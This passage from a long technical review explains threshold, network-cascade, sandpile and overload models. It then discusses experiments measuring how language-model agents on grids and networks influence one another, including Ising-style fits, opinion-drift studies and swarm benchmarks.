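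The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about 37% of them contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So at most one person riots in about half of these crowds. When Granovetter and his coworkers simulated the original crowd with people who gave extra weight to their friends, the most common result under most settings was also a single rioter.

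All this assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, instead let each person act with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m(T-L)}}$$

where $T$ is the person's threshold, $L$ is the percentage of the group already active, and a larger $m$ means less randomness. It is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the Ising model. They also let people stop taking part. One might expect that randomness in individuals would make the group harder to predict, but it made the group more predictable. The gap in the altered crowd shows why. With $m = 0.2$ and one person active, someone with threshold 2 joins with probability 45%, so the missing threshold hardly matters. Random actions can also start a cascade in a group that has nobody willing to go first.

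A language model's replies also vary by chance, so this version probably suits language-model agents better than the original. A crowd of them may be less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds than the famous example suggests, but more likely to start acting unprompted.

### Thresholds on a random network

Everyone in Granovetter's basic model responds to the whole crowd. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, instead linked each agent at random to a limited set of neighbours. An agent switches on when at least a fraction $\phi$ of its neighbours are on, and then stays on. At the start, all agents are off except one or a very small number.

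At first, an agent rarely has more than one active neighbour, because a small starting group in a large random network rarely has neighbours in common. So the agents that switch early are mostly those that need only one active neighbour, which are the agents with at most $1/\phi$ neighbours. Watts called these agents *vulnerable*. With $\phi = 0.18$, an agent with five neighbours is vulnerable, because one is 20% of five, but an agent with six is not.

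A global cascade, one that reaches a sizeable share of even an enormous network, can start from a single agent if

$$\sum_k k(k-1)\,\rho_k\,p_k > z$$

where $p_k$ is the proportion of agents with $k$ neighbours, $\rho_k$ is the probability that such an agent is vulnerable, and $z$ is the average number of neighbours. To see where this comes from, follow a random link to the agent at its end. Agents with many links are easier to reach, so the probability of arriving at one with $k$ neighbours is $kp_k/z$. If that agent is vulnerable, it switches on and can pass the change along its other $k-1$ links. The condition requires that each newly active agent activates more than one further agent on average.

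For $\phi = 0.18$ and links placed at random, the condition holds when the average number of neighbours is between about 1 and 5.8. Each active agent leads to about 1.9 more when the average is three, but only 0.34 when it is eight, so the cascade dies out. Below the lower limit, the network is in too many separate pieces for a cascade to spread far. Above the upper limit, most agents have too many neighbours for a single active one to activate them.

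The warning signs differ between the two limits. Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, and larger ones are steadily rarer. Near the upper limit, nearly all cascades are tiny, but in rare cases one spreads through the whole network. In one set of 1,000 trials near the upper limit, only one produced a global cascade. The shock that set it off was not unusual, and anyone who had watched only the other 999 trials would have concluded that the network was safe.

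Hubs have two opposite effects. A hub is rarely vulnerable because one active neighbour is a tiny fraction of its total. For a given average number of neighbours, a network with a few hubs and many poorly connected agents is therefore less likely to suffer a global cascade from a random shock. But a hub that switches on can reach many vulnerable agents at once. If 1% of agents belong to the main cluster of vulnerable agents, an agent with six neighbours has a 6% chance of being connected to that cluster, and a hub with 100 neighbours has a 63% chance.

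### Thresholds on a grid

Watts's calculation works because an agent's neighbours on a sparse random network are rarely neighbours of each other. On a grid, neighbourhoods overlap heavily, so several active agents can jointly influence the next one. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) analyses how far a choice can spread in such networks. In its model, each agent chooses the newer of two options if at least a fraction $q$ of its neighbours currently have it, and can switch back if the share falls below $q$.

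The *contagion threshold* of a network is the largest $q$ at which some finite group can spread the new option to an infinite population. It is a property of the network, whereas $q$ is a property of the agents:

| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, one neighbour on each side | 1/2 |
| Square grid, four neighbours | 1/4 |
| Square grid, eight neighbours | 3/8 |
| Square grid, 24 neighbours (up to two cells away in each direction) | 5/12 |
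| Hierarchy, one superior and $m$ subordinates each | $1/(m+1)$ |

The contagion thresholds for the grids come from considering a straight border between adopters and non-adopters. A non-adopter just outside the border has one adopter among its four von Neumann neighbours, or three among its eight Moore neighbours. If that share is smaller than $q$, the border can't advance. No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2.

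Take agents with $q = 0.3$ and a 3 by 3 block that has adopted the new option. With four neighbours, an agent needs two that have adopted it. No agent outside the block has more than one, so the block stays as it is forever. With eight neighbours, an agent needs three, and the block grows:

```
start           round 1         round 2         round 3
. . . . . . .   . . . . . . .   . . . . . . .   . . . 1 . . .
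. . . . . . .   . . . 1 . . .   . . 1 1 1 . .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .
. . 1 1 1 . .   . . 1 1 1 . .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .
. . 1 1 1 . .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .   1 1 1 1 1 1 1
. . 1 1 1 . .   . . 1 1 1 . .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .
. . . . . . .   . . . 1 . . .   . . 1 1 1 . .   . 1 1 1 1 1 .
. . . . . . .   . . . . . . .   . . . . . . .   . . . 1 . . .
```

The agent beside the middle of each edge joins first. The agents next to it then have three neighbours in the growing patch, and the corners follow. Switching a simulation from von Neumann to Moore neighbourhoods could therefore turn a contained failure into one that spreads across the grid, even if the agents' preferences stay the same.

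Extra neighbours helped the choice spread on the grid, but made the random network safer near its upper limit. On a grid, the extra links connect agents that already share neighbours, so several active agents can influence the same inactive agent together. On a random network, they mostly lead to distant agents that are still inactive, so each active neighbour counts for less.

Morris also showed that a new option cannot spread into a group if no member has adopted it and every member has more than a fraction $1-q$ of its neighbours inside the group. With $q = 0.3$, that means more than 70% of each member's neighbours. Unlike in the spatial prisoner's dilemma, the order of updating can affect these results only when $q$ exactly equals the contagion threshold.

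The threshold of 1/4 applies when the new option starts in one limited area. In *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation*, Lee and Valentinyi (2000) studied a grid where each agent has some chance of starting with the new option. They found that in a large enough population with four neighbours each, the option will almost surely reach everyone if it is the best choice whenever half of an agent's neighbours have it. Morris noted that this random starting pattern would raise the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2.

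Scattered starting points help adoption spread because they restart stalled borders. Suppose that an agent adopts once two of its four neighbours have, and a straight border reaches a 2 by 2 block of adopters. An agent beside the block has one adopter across the border and another in the block, so it adopts. The agent next to it then has two as well, and the whole row fills up. An error that several agents make independently could therefore spread under conditions that would stop an error starting in one place.

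In all these threshold models, agents make a choice based on how many of their neighbours have made it, regardless of the evidence for it. Agents can later reverse their choice in the models of Morris and of Macy and Evtushenko, but not in those of Granovetter and Watts. AI agents would behave similarly if they skipped a required check, or accepted a false claim, once enough of the agents they work with had done so. Experimenters have to estimate an AI agent's threshold from its behaviour, because the threshold isn't written down anywhere.

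### Long-distance links

Most infections can spread after a single contact, which researchers call *simple contagion*. In *complex contagion*, an agent changes only after contact with several sources. Damon Centola and Michael Macy made the distinction influential in 2007 by showing that long-distance links, which were thought to speed up all spreading, could stop complex contagion.

Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on each side. A simple contagion that starts with one agent moves two places in each direction per round, so it takes about 250 rounds to reach everyone. If the starting agent also has a link to the opposite side of the ring, a second outbreak begins there in the first round, and the contagion reaches everyone in about 125 rounds.

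If each agent instead needs two active neighbours, and two adjacent agents start active, the next agent on each side has links to both and becomes active too. The change moves one place in each direction per round and reaches everyone after 499 rounds. The long link no longer speeds up the spread, because the agent at its far end has only one active neighbour until the change arrives through nearby agents.

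Moving a link hinders the spread of a change more than adding one does. Suppose the agent just ahead of the advancing edge swaps its link to the second-nearest active agent for one to a distant inactive agent. Both it and the agent after it then have only one active neighbour, so the change stops on that side. If the same happens on the other side, the change cannot spread any further.

On large rings, some rewiring can still speed up complex contagion, because several long links occasionally lead to the same distant area. In simulations, more rewiring helps up to a point, beyond which the contagion may fail altogether. The outcome depends on how many local links survive. Morris gave an example in which each agent has many local links and fewer long ones. The number of agents that can be reached grows very fast with the number of steps, as in a random network, yet the contagion threshold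 can be close to the maximum of 1/2.

Which case applies to AI agents probably depends on the type of error. If an agent uses another's output without checking it, one mistaken source is enough to pass on the error, and a shortcut between distant teams spreads it further. If agents compare several sources before accepting a claim, errors are more likely to spread within close-knit teams whose members all read each other's work.

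### Overload

Unlike a choice, a load leaves its sender when it is passed on. The standard model of this is the sandpile, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. Each cell of a square grid holds some grains. A cell with four or more grains topples, passing one grain to each of its four neighbours. Grains that go over the edge leave the system.

Start with three grains in every cell of a 3 by 3 grid, so that every cell is one grain short of toppling, and add one grain at the centre:

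```
grain added   1 toppling    4 more        5 more
3 3 3         3 4 3         5 0 5         1 3 1
3 4 3         4 0 4         0 4 0         3 0 3
3 3 3         3 4 3         5 0 5         1 3 1
```

The centre topples and raises the four cells beside it to four grains each. They all topple, which puts four grains back in the centre and leaves five in each corner. The centre then topples again along with the four corners, and the grid comes to rest. One grain has caused ten topplings and sent 12 of the 28 grains over the edge, leaving 16.

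A second grain has a much smaller effect. If it lands in the centre or a corner, nothing topples, and if it lands in one of the other four cells, only that cell topples. The size of an avalanche depends mostly on how full the grid already is and very little on the grain that sets it off. Cells recover as soon as they topple, and the avalanche creates the spare room that prevents the next one.

The order in which cells topple does not affect the final grid or the number of topplings. An overloaded cell stays overloaded until it topples, because its neighbours can only add grains to it, and each toppling moves the same number of grains whenever it happens.

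The edges are essential, though, because grains can leave the grid only there. If the grid wrapped round, as in many of the simulations described earlier, its nine cells could hold at most 27 grains without toppling, so with 28 the avalanche would never end. Similarly, agents that can only pass tasks to each other, and can never finish or drop one, would pass them around forever once the tasks exceeded the group's total capacity.

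Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld argued that a large sandpile reaches a critical state by itself, whereas the Ising model reaches one only if a parameter is set to the right value. If grains arrive slowly, the pile fills until avalanches remove them as fast as they arrive, and then avalanches of all sizes occur. Watts compared the range of cascade sizes near the lower limit of his model with these avalanches, although his model describes the spread of a choice.

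Sandpile cells pass grains only to adjacent cells. In many real networks, traffic finds a new route when part of the network fails, and the extra load can turn up far away. Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled this in 2002. Each pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load $L$ is the number of such paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

$$C = (1 + \alpha)L$$

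where $L$ is the load before anything fails and $\alpha$ is the spare margin. When a node fails, the paths change. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails too, and the process repeats.

A ring of five agents, numbered 1 to 5, is small enough to check by hand. An agent's load here is the number of paths on which it is an intermediate step. Each agent starts with a load of 1, because it links its two neighbours. If agent 5 fails, the ring becomes a line from 1 to 4. Agent 5's neighbours, agents 1 and 4, now carry nothing, while agents 2 and 3 each carry two paths, twice their original load. Unless $\alpha$ is at least 1, agents 2 and 3 both fail and leave agents 1 and 4 cut off from each other. A search for damage that covered only agent 5's neighbours would miss these failures.

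Motter and Lai found that networks in which a few nodes carry most of the load are particularly vulnerable to cascading failure. Losing one of those nodes can break up much of the network, while losing a random node usually does little damage. Failed nodes in this model never return, unlike the cells in a sandpile model.

An AI system might fail in this way if an agent reached a limit on its requests or memory and other agents had to take over its work. For example, suppose five agents share 100 tasks equally and each can handle 24. If one fails, the other four have 25 tasks each, and all of them are overloaded. If ten agents share the tasks and each can handle 12, the margin is still 20%, but the loss of one leaves the others with about 11 tasks each, and none is overloaded. However, if all messages pass through one coordinating agent, spare capacity in the other agents doesn't protect the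 system against its loss, because none of them can replace it.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The final state alone does not show why fifty agents all approved a faulty plan. One test is to give every agent modest evidence against it. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that conformity based on penalties, or on a direct benefit from doing what others do, grows stronger as more people join, whereas an information cascade remains as weak as when it started. The agents who review the plan next should therefore return to their own judgement if the earlier agents approved it because they inferred from previous approvals that it was sound. If agents approved it because most of their neighbours had, the evidence will have little effect until enough of those neighbours change.

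Another test is to change what the agents can see. Agents that herd by inference should make fewer mistakes if they see the reasons for earlier choices as well as the choices. Hiding some neighbours' choices from an agent can stop threshold contagion if the choices it still sees are too few to reach its threshold. Neither measure would help agents that fail from overload, because they need less work or more capacity even if they know what is going wrong.

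## Experiments with language models placed on fixed grids

Unlike agents in the classic models, language-model agents have no written rule for responding to their neighbours, so researchers have to estimate how they respond from a record of their replies. Two studies from 2026 did this with versions of the S-shaped formula from the Ising model. De Nobili found that agents on a square grid mostly followed their own bias, whereas *Physics of Agents* found that neighbours' opinions best predicted what an agent would do next.

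### A grid of yes and no

The prompt in De Nobili's simulation contained the neighbours' states but no topic and no reward for matching them, and it allowed agents to reply only "yes" or "no". The agents ran on three small models that anyone can download, llama3.1:8b, phi4-mini:3.8b and mistral:7b, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

De Nobili varied only the grid size and the *sampler temperature*, which sets how random each reply is. Near zero, the program always takes the model's most probable reply, while at very high values every reply becomes equally likely. The temperatures ranged from 0.05 to about 3.2. Near the temperature where agreement broke down, a run on a grid with sides of $L$ cells lasted about $2L^2$ rounds, and only the last 30% counted towards the results. One such run on the largest grid took about 3 million queries.

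At low temperatures, the grids filled with a single answer. Nearly all llama agents agreed at temperatures up to 0.2, but their average state was only 0.2 to 0.3 at temperatures of 1.0 and above. Agreement among phi4-mini agents broke down over a narrower range of temperatures. Mistral agents stayed close to full agreement even at a temperature of 3.2. Someone who saw only these grids might well conclude that the agents had influenced one another.

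To check whether the agents preferred one of the words, De Nobili swapped the labels in half of the runs. In those runs, neighbours saw a cell in state +1 as "no", and a cell that replied "no" went into state +1. If agents only followed their neighbours, both sets of runs would end on the positive side about as often as on the negative side. If they preferred "yes", the ordinary runs would end on the positive side and the swapped runs on the negative side.

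The results for phi4-mini and llama are consistent with a preference for a particular word. On 20 by 20 grids, at the temperature where each model's groups fluctuated most, the average state was about +0.65 in one half of the phi4-mini runs and −0.65 in the other. For llama it was about +0.8 and −0.8. The values in the two halves did not overlap for either model.

Mistral's results were about +1 in the ordinary runs but only −0.5 in the swapped ones. De Nobili attributes this to the strength of Mistral's bias, but that explanation is doubtful because a complete swap reverses the effect of any word preference, however strong, without changing its size. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs, such as how the program treated replies that were neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no".

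### Measuring influence and bias

Whenever the program updated a cell, it recorded the reply and the sum $k$ of the neighbours' states. De Nobili worked out how often agents answered "yes" at each value of $k$ and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = 2(h + Jk)$$

This is the Ising formula in another form. The height of the line at $k = 0$ gives the bias $h$, and its slope gives the coupling $J$, the strength of each neighbour's influence. The method uses only the replies, so it works even for a model whose internals are secret.

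For llama at the lowest temperature, $J$ was about 0.35 and $h$ about 2.8. Putting these values into the formula gives the probability that an agent says "yes":

| Neighbours saying "yes" | $k$ | With the measured bias | With the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 99.98% | 94% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 1 | −2 | 98.5% | 20% |
| 0 | −4 | 94% | 6% |

An agent whose four neighbours all say "no" still says "yes" with probability 0.94, compared with 0.06 if it had no bias towards "yes". It is about 250 times as likely to say "no" when all four neighbours say "no" as when all four say "yes", but "no" remains so rare that the neighbours' influence hardly changes the group.

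De Nobili compares the bias $h$ with the coupling $J$, which gives a ratio of 8 for llama, and suggests that agreement becomes informative only when the ratio is about 1 or less. That standard seems too strict, because an agent's four neighbours exert a combined pull of $4J$ when they are unanimous, which is enough to overcome the bias if the ratio is below 4. Llama's ratio is still above 4, and so is that of mistral, which had a bias of about 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4 and a coupling of only 0.1 to 0.2. Phi4-mini had a bias of about 2.7 at low temperatures and a coupling close to zero.

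Removing the bias would not be enough to make a large grid of llama agents agree. A coupling of 0.35 is below the Ising tipping point of 0.44, so patches of "yes" and "no" would keep forming and dissolving. Raising the temperature does not help either, because it weakens the coupling as well as the bias.

The main weakness of the fit is that it has little data on disagreement. When nearly every agent answers "yes", very few have four neighbours that answer "no", and those cases best show whether neighbours can change an agent's answer. De Nobili gave more weight to values of $k$ with many records and, for mistral, combined records from adjacent temperatures, but mistral's estimates are still the least certain.

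A researcher could measure the same thing with less computation and without a grid. Four neighbours with two possible states make only 16 arrangements, so the researcher could query the model thousands of times with each one. This would also show whether the order in which the prompt lists the neighbours matters, which the formula assumes it does not.

### Three exponents and a coincidence

Physicists often classify a model by how its fluctuations near a tipping point grow with the size of the system. De Nobili measured them with

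$$\chi = \frac{N}{T}\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle |m|\rangle^2\right)$$

where $T$ is the sampler temperature, $m$ is the average state of the grid, and the angle brackets stand for averages over the late rounds and over runs. For each grid size, $\chi$ reaches a peak at some temperature. In the Ising model on a square grid, the height of the peak grows in proportion to $L^{1.75}$, so doubling the side multiplies it by about 3.4. Many other systems share this exponent even though their details differ.

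The exponent was 1.02 ± 0.05 for llama, 1.75 ± 0.13 for phi4-mini and 2.01 ± 0.04 for mistral. The phi4-mini value matches that of the Ising model, but De Nobili considers the match a coincidence. In the Ising model, fluctuations grow because neighbours influence one another and form patches as wide as the grid, but phi4-mini agents barely respond to their neighbours. Instead, their bias changes with temperature, dropping from about 2.7 to almost nothing within a temperature range of about 0.2. This drop produces a sharp peak, and the grids, with sides of 10 to 24 cells, cover too narrow a range of sizes to distinguish one kind of growth from another.

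De Nobili notes that agents that act independently should give an exponent of 0, because their random choices average out on a larger grid, so the coincidence still needs explaining. One possible cause is lasting differences between runs. The formula averages over runs and then multiplies by $N$, so even a modest difference of this kind produces a large $\chi$ on a large grid.

Mistral's figures fit this explanation well. If $|m|$ is 1 in half of the runs and 0.5 in the other half, the bracketed part of the formula is 0.625 − 0.5625, or 0.0625. On a grid with sides of 35 cells, that gives a $\chi$ of 64 to 77 at temperatures from 1.2 down to 1.0, where the peak lies. The reported peak is about 80. A fixed difference between runs would also make $\chi$ grow in proportion to $N$, giving an exponent of exactly 2. Mistral's exponent may therefore reflect the lopsided label swap more than how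 the agents behave together.

De Nobili suggests that a human overseer could most easily steer a group of agents at the temperature where the peak occurs. Relying on this would be risky if part of the peak comes from differences between runs. The estimates of $J$ and $h$ are more reliable because they come from individual updates.

### Groups that exchange reasons

*Physics of Agents*, a paper from Stanford University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, simulated discussion within about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents. Some groups occupied a square grid with four neighbours per agent, or a triangular one with six. Others used random networks in which a link could be friendly or unfriendly.

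The agents answered competition mathematics problems with two answer options, or said whether they agreed with a political statement such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". Each agent had its own background, either a worked solution to a different mathematics problem or, for the political statements, a description of a person's circumstances, politics and personality.

Each run lasted eight rounds, and all agents updated at the same time. In each round, an agent voted five times, and the majority vote became its state. It then wrote a two-sentence message with its answer and strongest reason. Each recipient's prompt listed the messages under two headings, one for sources the recipient tends to agree with and one for sources it tends to disagree with.

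The researchers fitted a rule that amounts to

$$P(+1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a k_f + b k_u + g)}}$$

where $k_f$ is the sum of the friendly neighbours' states, $k_u$ is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours, and $g$ is the agent's own leaning, which the program estimates from the agent's background and the question. Across the four models and both kinds of question, the friendly pull $a$ lay between 0.99 and 3.03. The unfriendly pull $b$ lay between −0.47 and 0.73 and was usually positive. So most agents moved slightly towards the neighbours they supposedly disagreed with. Only GPT-4o-mini agents discussing politics clearly moved away from them. A group can stay divided if unfriendly links push its two camps apart, and these links were mostly too weak to do so.

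The team fitted the rule to half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Because agents seldom changed sides, they averaged the accuracy over four cases: agents that stayed at +1, stayed at −1, switched to +1 or switched to −1. A rule that always predicts no change for the next round scores 50% on this measure. The fitted rule scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round, and 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the opening votes.

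For GPT-4o-mini, the team also tested the rule on grids after fitting it only to random networks. The last two columns of the table give the scores of a rival rule in which each agent responds to the average opinion of the whole group:

| Grid and questions | Neighbours, next round | Neighbours, eight rounds | Group average, next round | Group average, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, political | 92.6% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
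| Square, mathematics | 94.7% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 60.1% |
| Triangular, political | 85.3% | 73.2% | 64.9% | 62.4% |
| Triangular, mathematics | 88.1% | 59.7% | 73.4% | 56.9% |

On the square grid, knowing an agent's neighbours improved the prediction for the next round by more than 20 points. This is good evidence that the agents responded to their particular neighbours. The advantage shrank over eight rounds, as errors built up.

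There is also a limit to what any rule could predict, because the same agents often reached different kinds of outcome when the researchers ran them four times on the same question and network. Simulations with the fitted rule still reproduced the overall mix of outcomes fairly well, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, although the simulated agents changed sides too often. In one example, a group kept its initial majority in all four runs on a random network and reversed it in all four on a square grid. The researchers say such a clear effect of topology is uncommon.

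### Better answers, but also drift

Discussion improved the groups' answers to the mathematics problems. With every model, groups moved from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. When the researchers let the fitted pull differ between correct and incorrect neighbours, friendly neighbours with the right answer pulled 11% to 17% harder than those with the wrong one.

This does not prove that correct messages were more persuasive. The rule only roughly estimates each agent's own leaning, so an agent that would have corrected itself on a second attempt would also seem to respond more strongly to correct neighbours. Having agents answer repeatedly without messages would separate the two explanations.

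On political questions, three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of groups that leaned right rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma-3n-E4B, from 52% to 67% with Qwen3.5-9B, and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed at about 53%. Agreeing was the left-leaning answer for six statements and the right-leaning answer for the other six, so that a general tendency to agree would not look like a political shift. Twelve statements are too few to show how these models would drift on politics in general.

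Llama's groups drifted differently. The share that favoured the option coded as +1 fell from 39% to 16% over the eight rounds. The correct answers to the mathematics problems were evenly divided between the two codes, so greater accuracy could not explain the shift. The agents apparently had a slight preference for one label, and discussion amplified it.

A bias can therefore matter even when neighbours strongly influence each other. In the Ising model, a small bias makes little difference to an agent whose neighbours strongly agree, but it sways agents whose neighbours are evenly divided. Those agents then influence others, so a group can end up on the favoured side even though the bias would be hard to detect in any one agent.

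### Changing the timing and the models

The agents in all of these experiments updated simultaneously, and the dispute over the spatial prisoner's dilemma shows how much that can affect results. The most common type of agent never changed sides, and the second most common changed sides more than twice. *Physics of Agents* notes that simultaneous updating can itself produce such oscillations.

The team therefore ran GPT-4o-mini agents that each reconsidered at random moments, about four times per run. On networks not used for fitting, a version of the rule adapted to this timing predicted 78.5% of states correctly for political questions and 65.9% for mathematics. Predicting that no agent would change would have scored 76.9% and 65.0%. These are ordinary percentages, so they are not comparable with the scores in the table. Leads of 1.6 and 0.9 points are weak evidence that the rule still works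 when the timing changes. The test was also hard to do well on, because agents that seldom reconsider make few changes to predict.

The researchers also tried newer models in a group of 64 agents. Half used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and half used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The refitted rule predicted the next round with 81.9% accuracy for politics and 80.0% for mathematics, on the same measure as in the table.

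Neighbours mattered less to this group when it discussed mathematics. Over eight rounds, the rule based on the group average scored 70.9%, compared with 67.4% for the rule based on neighbours. Perhaps more capable agents tend to reach the right answer regardless of their neighbours. The experiment used a single random network and one run per question, so it doesn't show how these models would behave on a grid.

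### Why neighbours mattered more in one study

The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. Its friendly pull in *Physics of Agents* was 1.94 for mathematics and 2.34 for politics. The equivalent figure from De Nobili is $2J$, or 0.7, so the pull looks about three times as strong when agents exchange messages.

However, much of that gap may come from how the researchers recorded opinions. An agent that votes "yes" 70% of the time will produce a "yes" majority in five votes 84% of the time. In this case, taking the majority nearly doubles the log odds, and with them the apparent pull. But De Nobili's value comes from the lowest temperature, and the coupling was weaker at higher temperatures. The comparison is too rough to show how much the messages added.

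The studies differ more clearly in how they chose their questions. *Physics of Agents* put every candidate question to each of the 32 agents eight times and kept the questions that produced the most divided replies, because discussion can't change anything if a model always gives the same answer. This makes sense in a study of influence, but it removes the cases where bias is strongest. De Nobili's question had no content, so little competed with a model's habit of saying "yes".

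Even after this filtering, the Llama agents clearly favored one of the two options, which accounted for about 87% of their states on political statements and nearly 80% on mathematics problems. A rule based only on an agent's background and the question did little better than chance for three of the four models, but it could easily have missed a real bias because it reduced each background and each question to three numbers.

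The prompts also differed in how they presented neighbours. Telling an agent that it tends to agree with certain sources comes close to telling it to follow them. De Nobili's prompt did not include an explanation of what the neighbours' states meant. In Wang's experiment, where the scoring rule rewarded matching, agents followed their neighbours' majority in every query. So the same kind of model may follow its neighbours or largely ignore them, depending on how the prompt describes them.

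A message that contains a reason also gives an agent more to respond to than a bare vote. A simpler system shows that message content can matter even when the topology stays the same. In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) trained neural networks with about 2,200 parameters each to act as cells on a ring or grid. Each cell sent its neighbours a vote and seven other numbers, and the cells had to agree on which of two states had been more common at the start.

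When Singh scrambled the messages between two groups of cells, the cells took longer to agree, and the delay was greater on larger rings. The remaining disagreement was concentrated along the border between the groups. Cells trained with scrambled messages did somewhat better. Singh trained the cells specifically to reach agreement, whereas the language models in the other two studies were not trained to operate on a grid.

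A researcher could test which of these differences matters most by putting Llama agents on De Nobili's grid and then adding a real question, reasons, personal backgrounds and friendly labels one at a time. Until someone does this, the balance between influence and bias is best treated as specific to the model, prompt and question. De Nobili recommends measuring this balance before deploying a group of agents, which seems sensible as long as the test uses the questions the agents will face in practice.

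### The prisoner's dilemma on a ring

In an earlier experiment, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models cooperate more when they keep meeting the same neighbours. Their paper, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeats an experiment done on people, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the players. They arranged the players in a ring and linked each to the nearest two, four or six others. In each round, a player either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected against all of them. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour two, four or six times as much.

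Suppose each player has two neighbours and the benefit is six times the cost. If everyone cooperates, each player receives 120 points and gives up 20, for a gain of 100 per round. If everyone defects, they all earn nothing. But a player saves 20 points in the current round by defecting, whatever its neighbours do.

In the original experiment, people kept cooperating on a fixed ring when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about half the time in every condition. GPT-4 agents cooperated often when they had two neighbours and the benefit was high, but much less on denser rings. In a direct comparison with eight players, GPT-4 agents cooperated more in a well-mixed population than on a fixed ring, the reverse of what people did.

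These results do not contradict the finding that clusters protect cooperators on a grid, because that protection depends on players copying their most successful neighbours. Han and colleagues showed the agents how many points their neighbours had earned but did not tell them to copy anyone. They also asked the models to pretend to be human, so the experiment tested how well the models imitate people, and they may play differently without that instruction. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may also play differently.

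### A language model in Schelling's city

Agents in Schelling's model can move, which makes a language-model version harder to build. Blando and colleagues used a 20 by 20 grid with about 80% of the cells occupied and a fifth of the agents in the minority group. An agent was content if at least 70% of its neighbours were like itself, and a language model did the counting for one agent.

The program described each neighbour to the language model in words, and the model called one of two functions to add the neighbour to the count of similar or different agents. The ordinary rule then determined whether the agent should move, and the program picked the new cell at random. Because the model made neither choice, the experiment could not show whether the model had any preference about neighbours.

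Blando and colleagues ran preliminary checks on this narrow task with Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The larger models passed, but small ones could misjudge which neighbours were similar, call the wrong function or become unusable when they had several neighbours to count.

The finding that the language model did not change the group's behaviour is weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared the share of content agents, which they estimated to within an interval 0.1 wide. The language model was one agent in 320, or about 0.003 of the population, so it could have been wrong every time without a visible effect unless its moves had disturbed many others.

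A full test would need a language model behind every agent. At the speed Blando and colleagues recorded, a single run with 320 agents querying the model one at a time would take around 40 hours, and twenty runs would take more than a month. Faster hardware and parallel queries would greatly reduce this time. A full test could drop the fixed threshold and let the agents decide when to move, which is the part of Schelling's model that a language model could change.

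## Experiments with agents that move and act in grid worlds

Agents in Schelling's city can only stay put or move. In a *grid world*, a simulated map made of cells, agents may also gather food, push objects, send messages or attack one another, and each agent's actions change the map for the others. These experiments are closer to the work people give AI agents than grids where agents only answer "yes" or "no", but the group's behavior is harder to explain.

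### What changes when agents move

When agents cannot move, a warning has to pass from cell to cell. An agent that can move may hear the warning, travel ten cells and repeat it to agents that were never near the sender. It may also wander out of range and miss what the others say. The communication topology then depends on where the agents choose to go, so a researcher cannot fix it in advance.

Space can also constrain agents. If only one agent fits in a cell, a crowd around a food source keeps everyone else from eating. Boundaries may block messages as well as movement. Hyodo's grid world contains a café and a library, and an agent in the café cannot exchange messages with one standing just outside.

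When resources can run out, agents affect each other without communicating. An agent that eats the last food in an area changes what the next visitor does, even if the two never meet. Hiding neighbouring agents from each other is therefore not enough to test for influence, because they can still affect each other through their surroundings.

These experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind used small grid worlds to study what they called *sequential social dilemmas*. In one, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other agent. Agents that trained where apples were scarce learned to fire more often. Melting Pot, a 2021 collection of such worlds, tests how well agents perform with partners they did not encounter in training. *Emergence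 World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) cites both as forerunners of its simulated town.

An agent trained from scratch starts with no information about apples or beams, so its aggression is a response to the rewards. A language-model agent has already been trained on text about hunger, theft and games, so its behaviour may depend on how the prompt describes the world as well as on the results of its actions.

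### Five tasks with a small field of view

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SwarmBench, the most systematic test of coordination in a grid world. Its five tasks imitate wolves hunting, fireflies flashing in time, ants foraging, birds flocking and ants carrying a load together. Each agent saw the 5 by 5 square of cells around it and received short, anonymous messages that nearby agents had sent in the previous round. The agents had no leader and no training or worked examples for the tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested thirteen models, running each one five times per task for 100 rounds per run.

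No model did best at every task. Scores were generally highest for flocking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini did well at hunting and foraging, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was particularly good at synchronizing. In the transport task, several agents had to push together to move a large, irregular block away from an exit, and eleven of the thirteen models had an average score of zero. The exceptions, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are both reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. That may have helped their agents push together.

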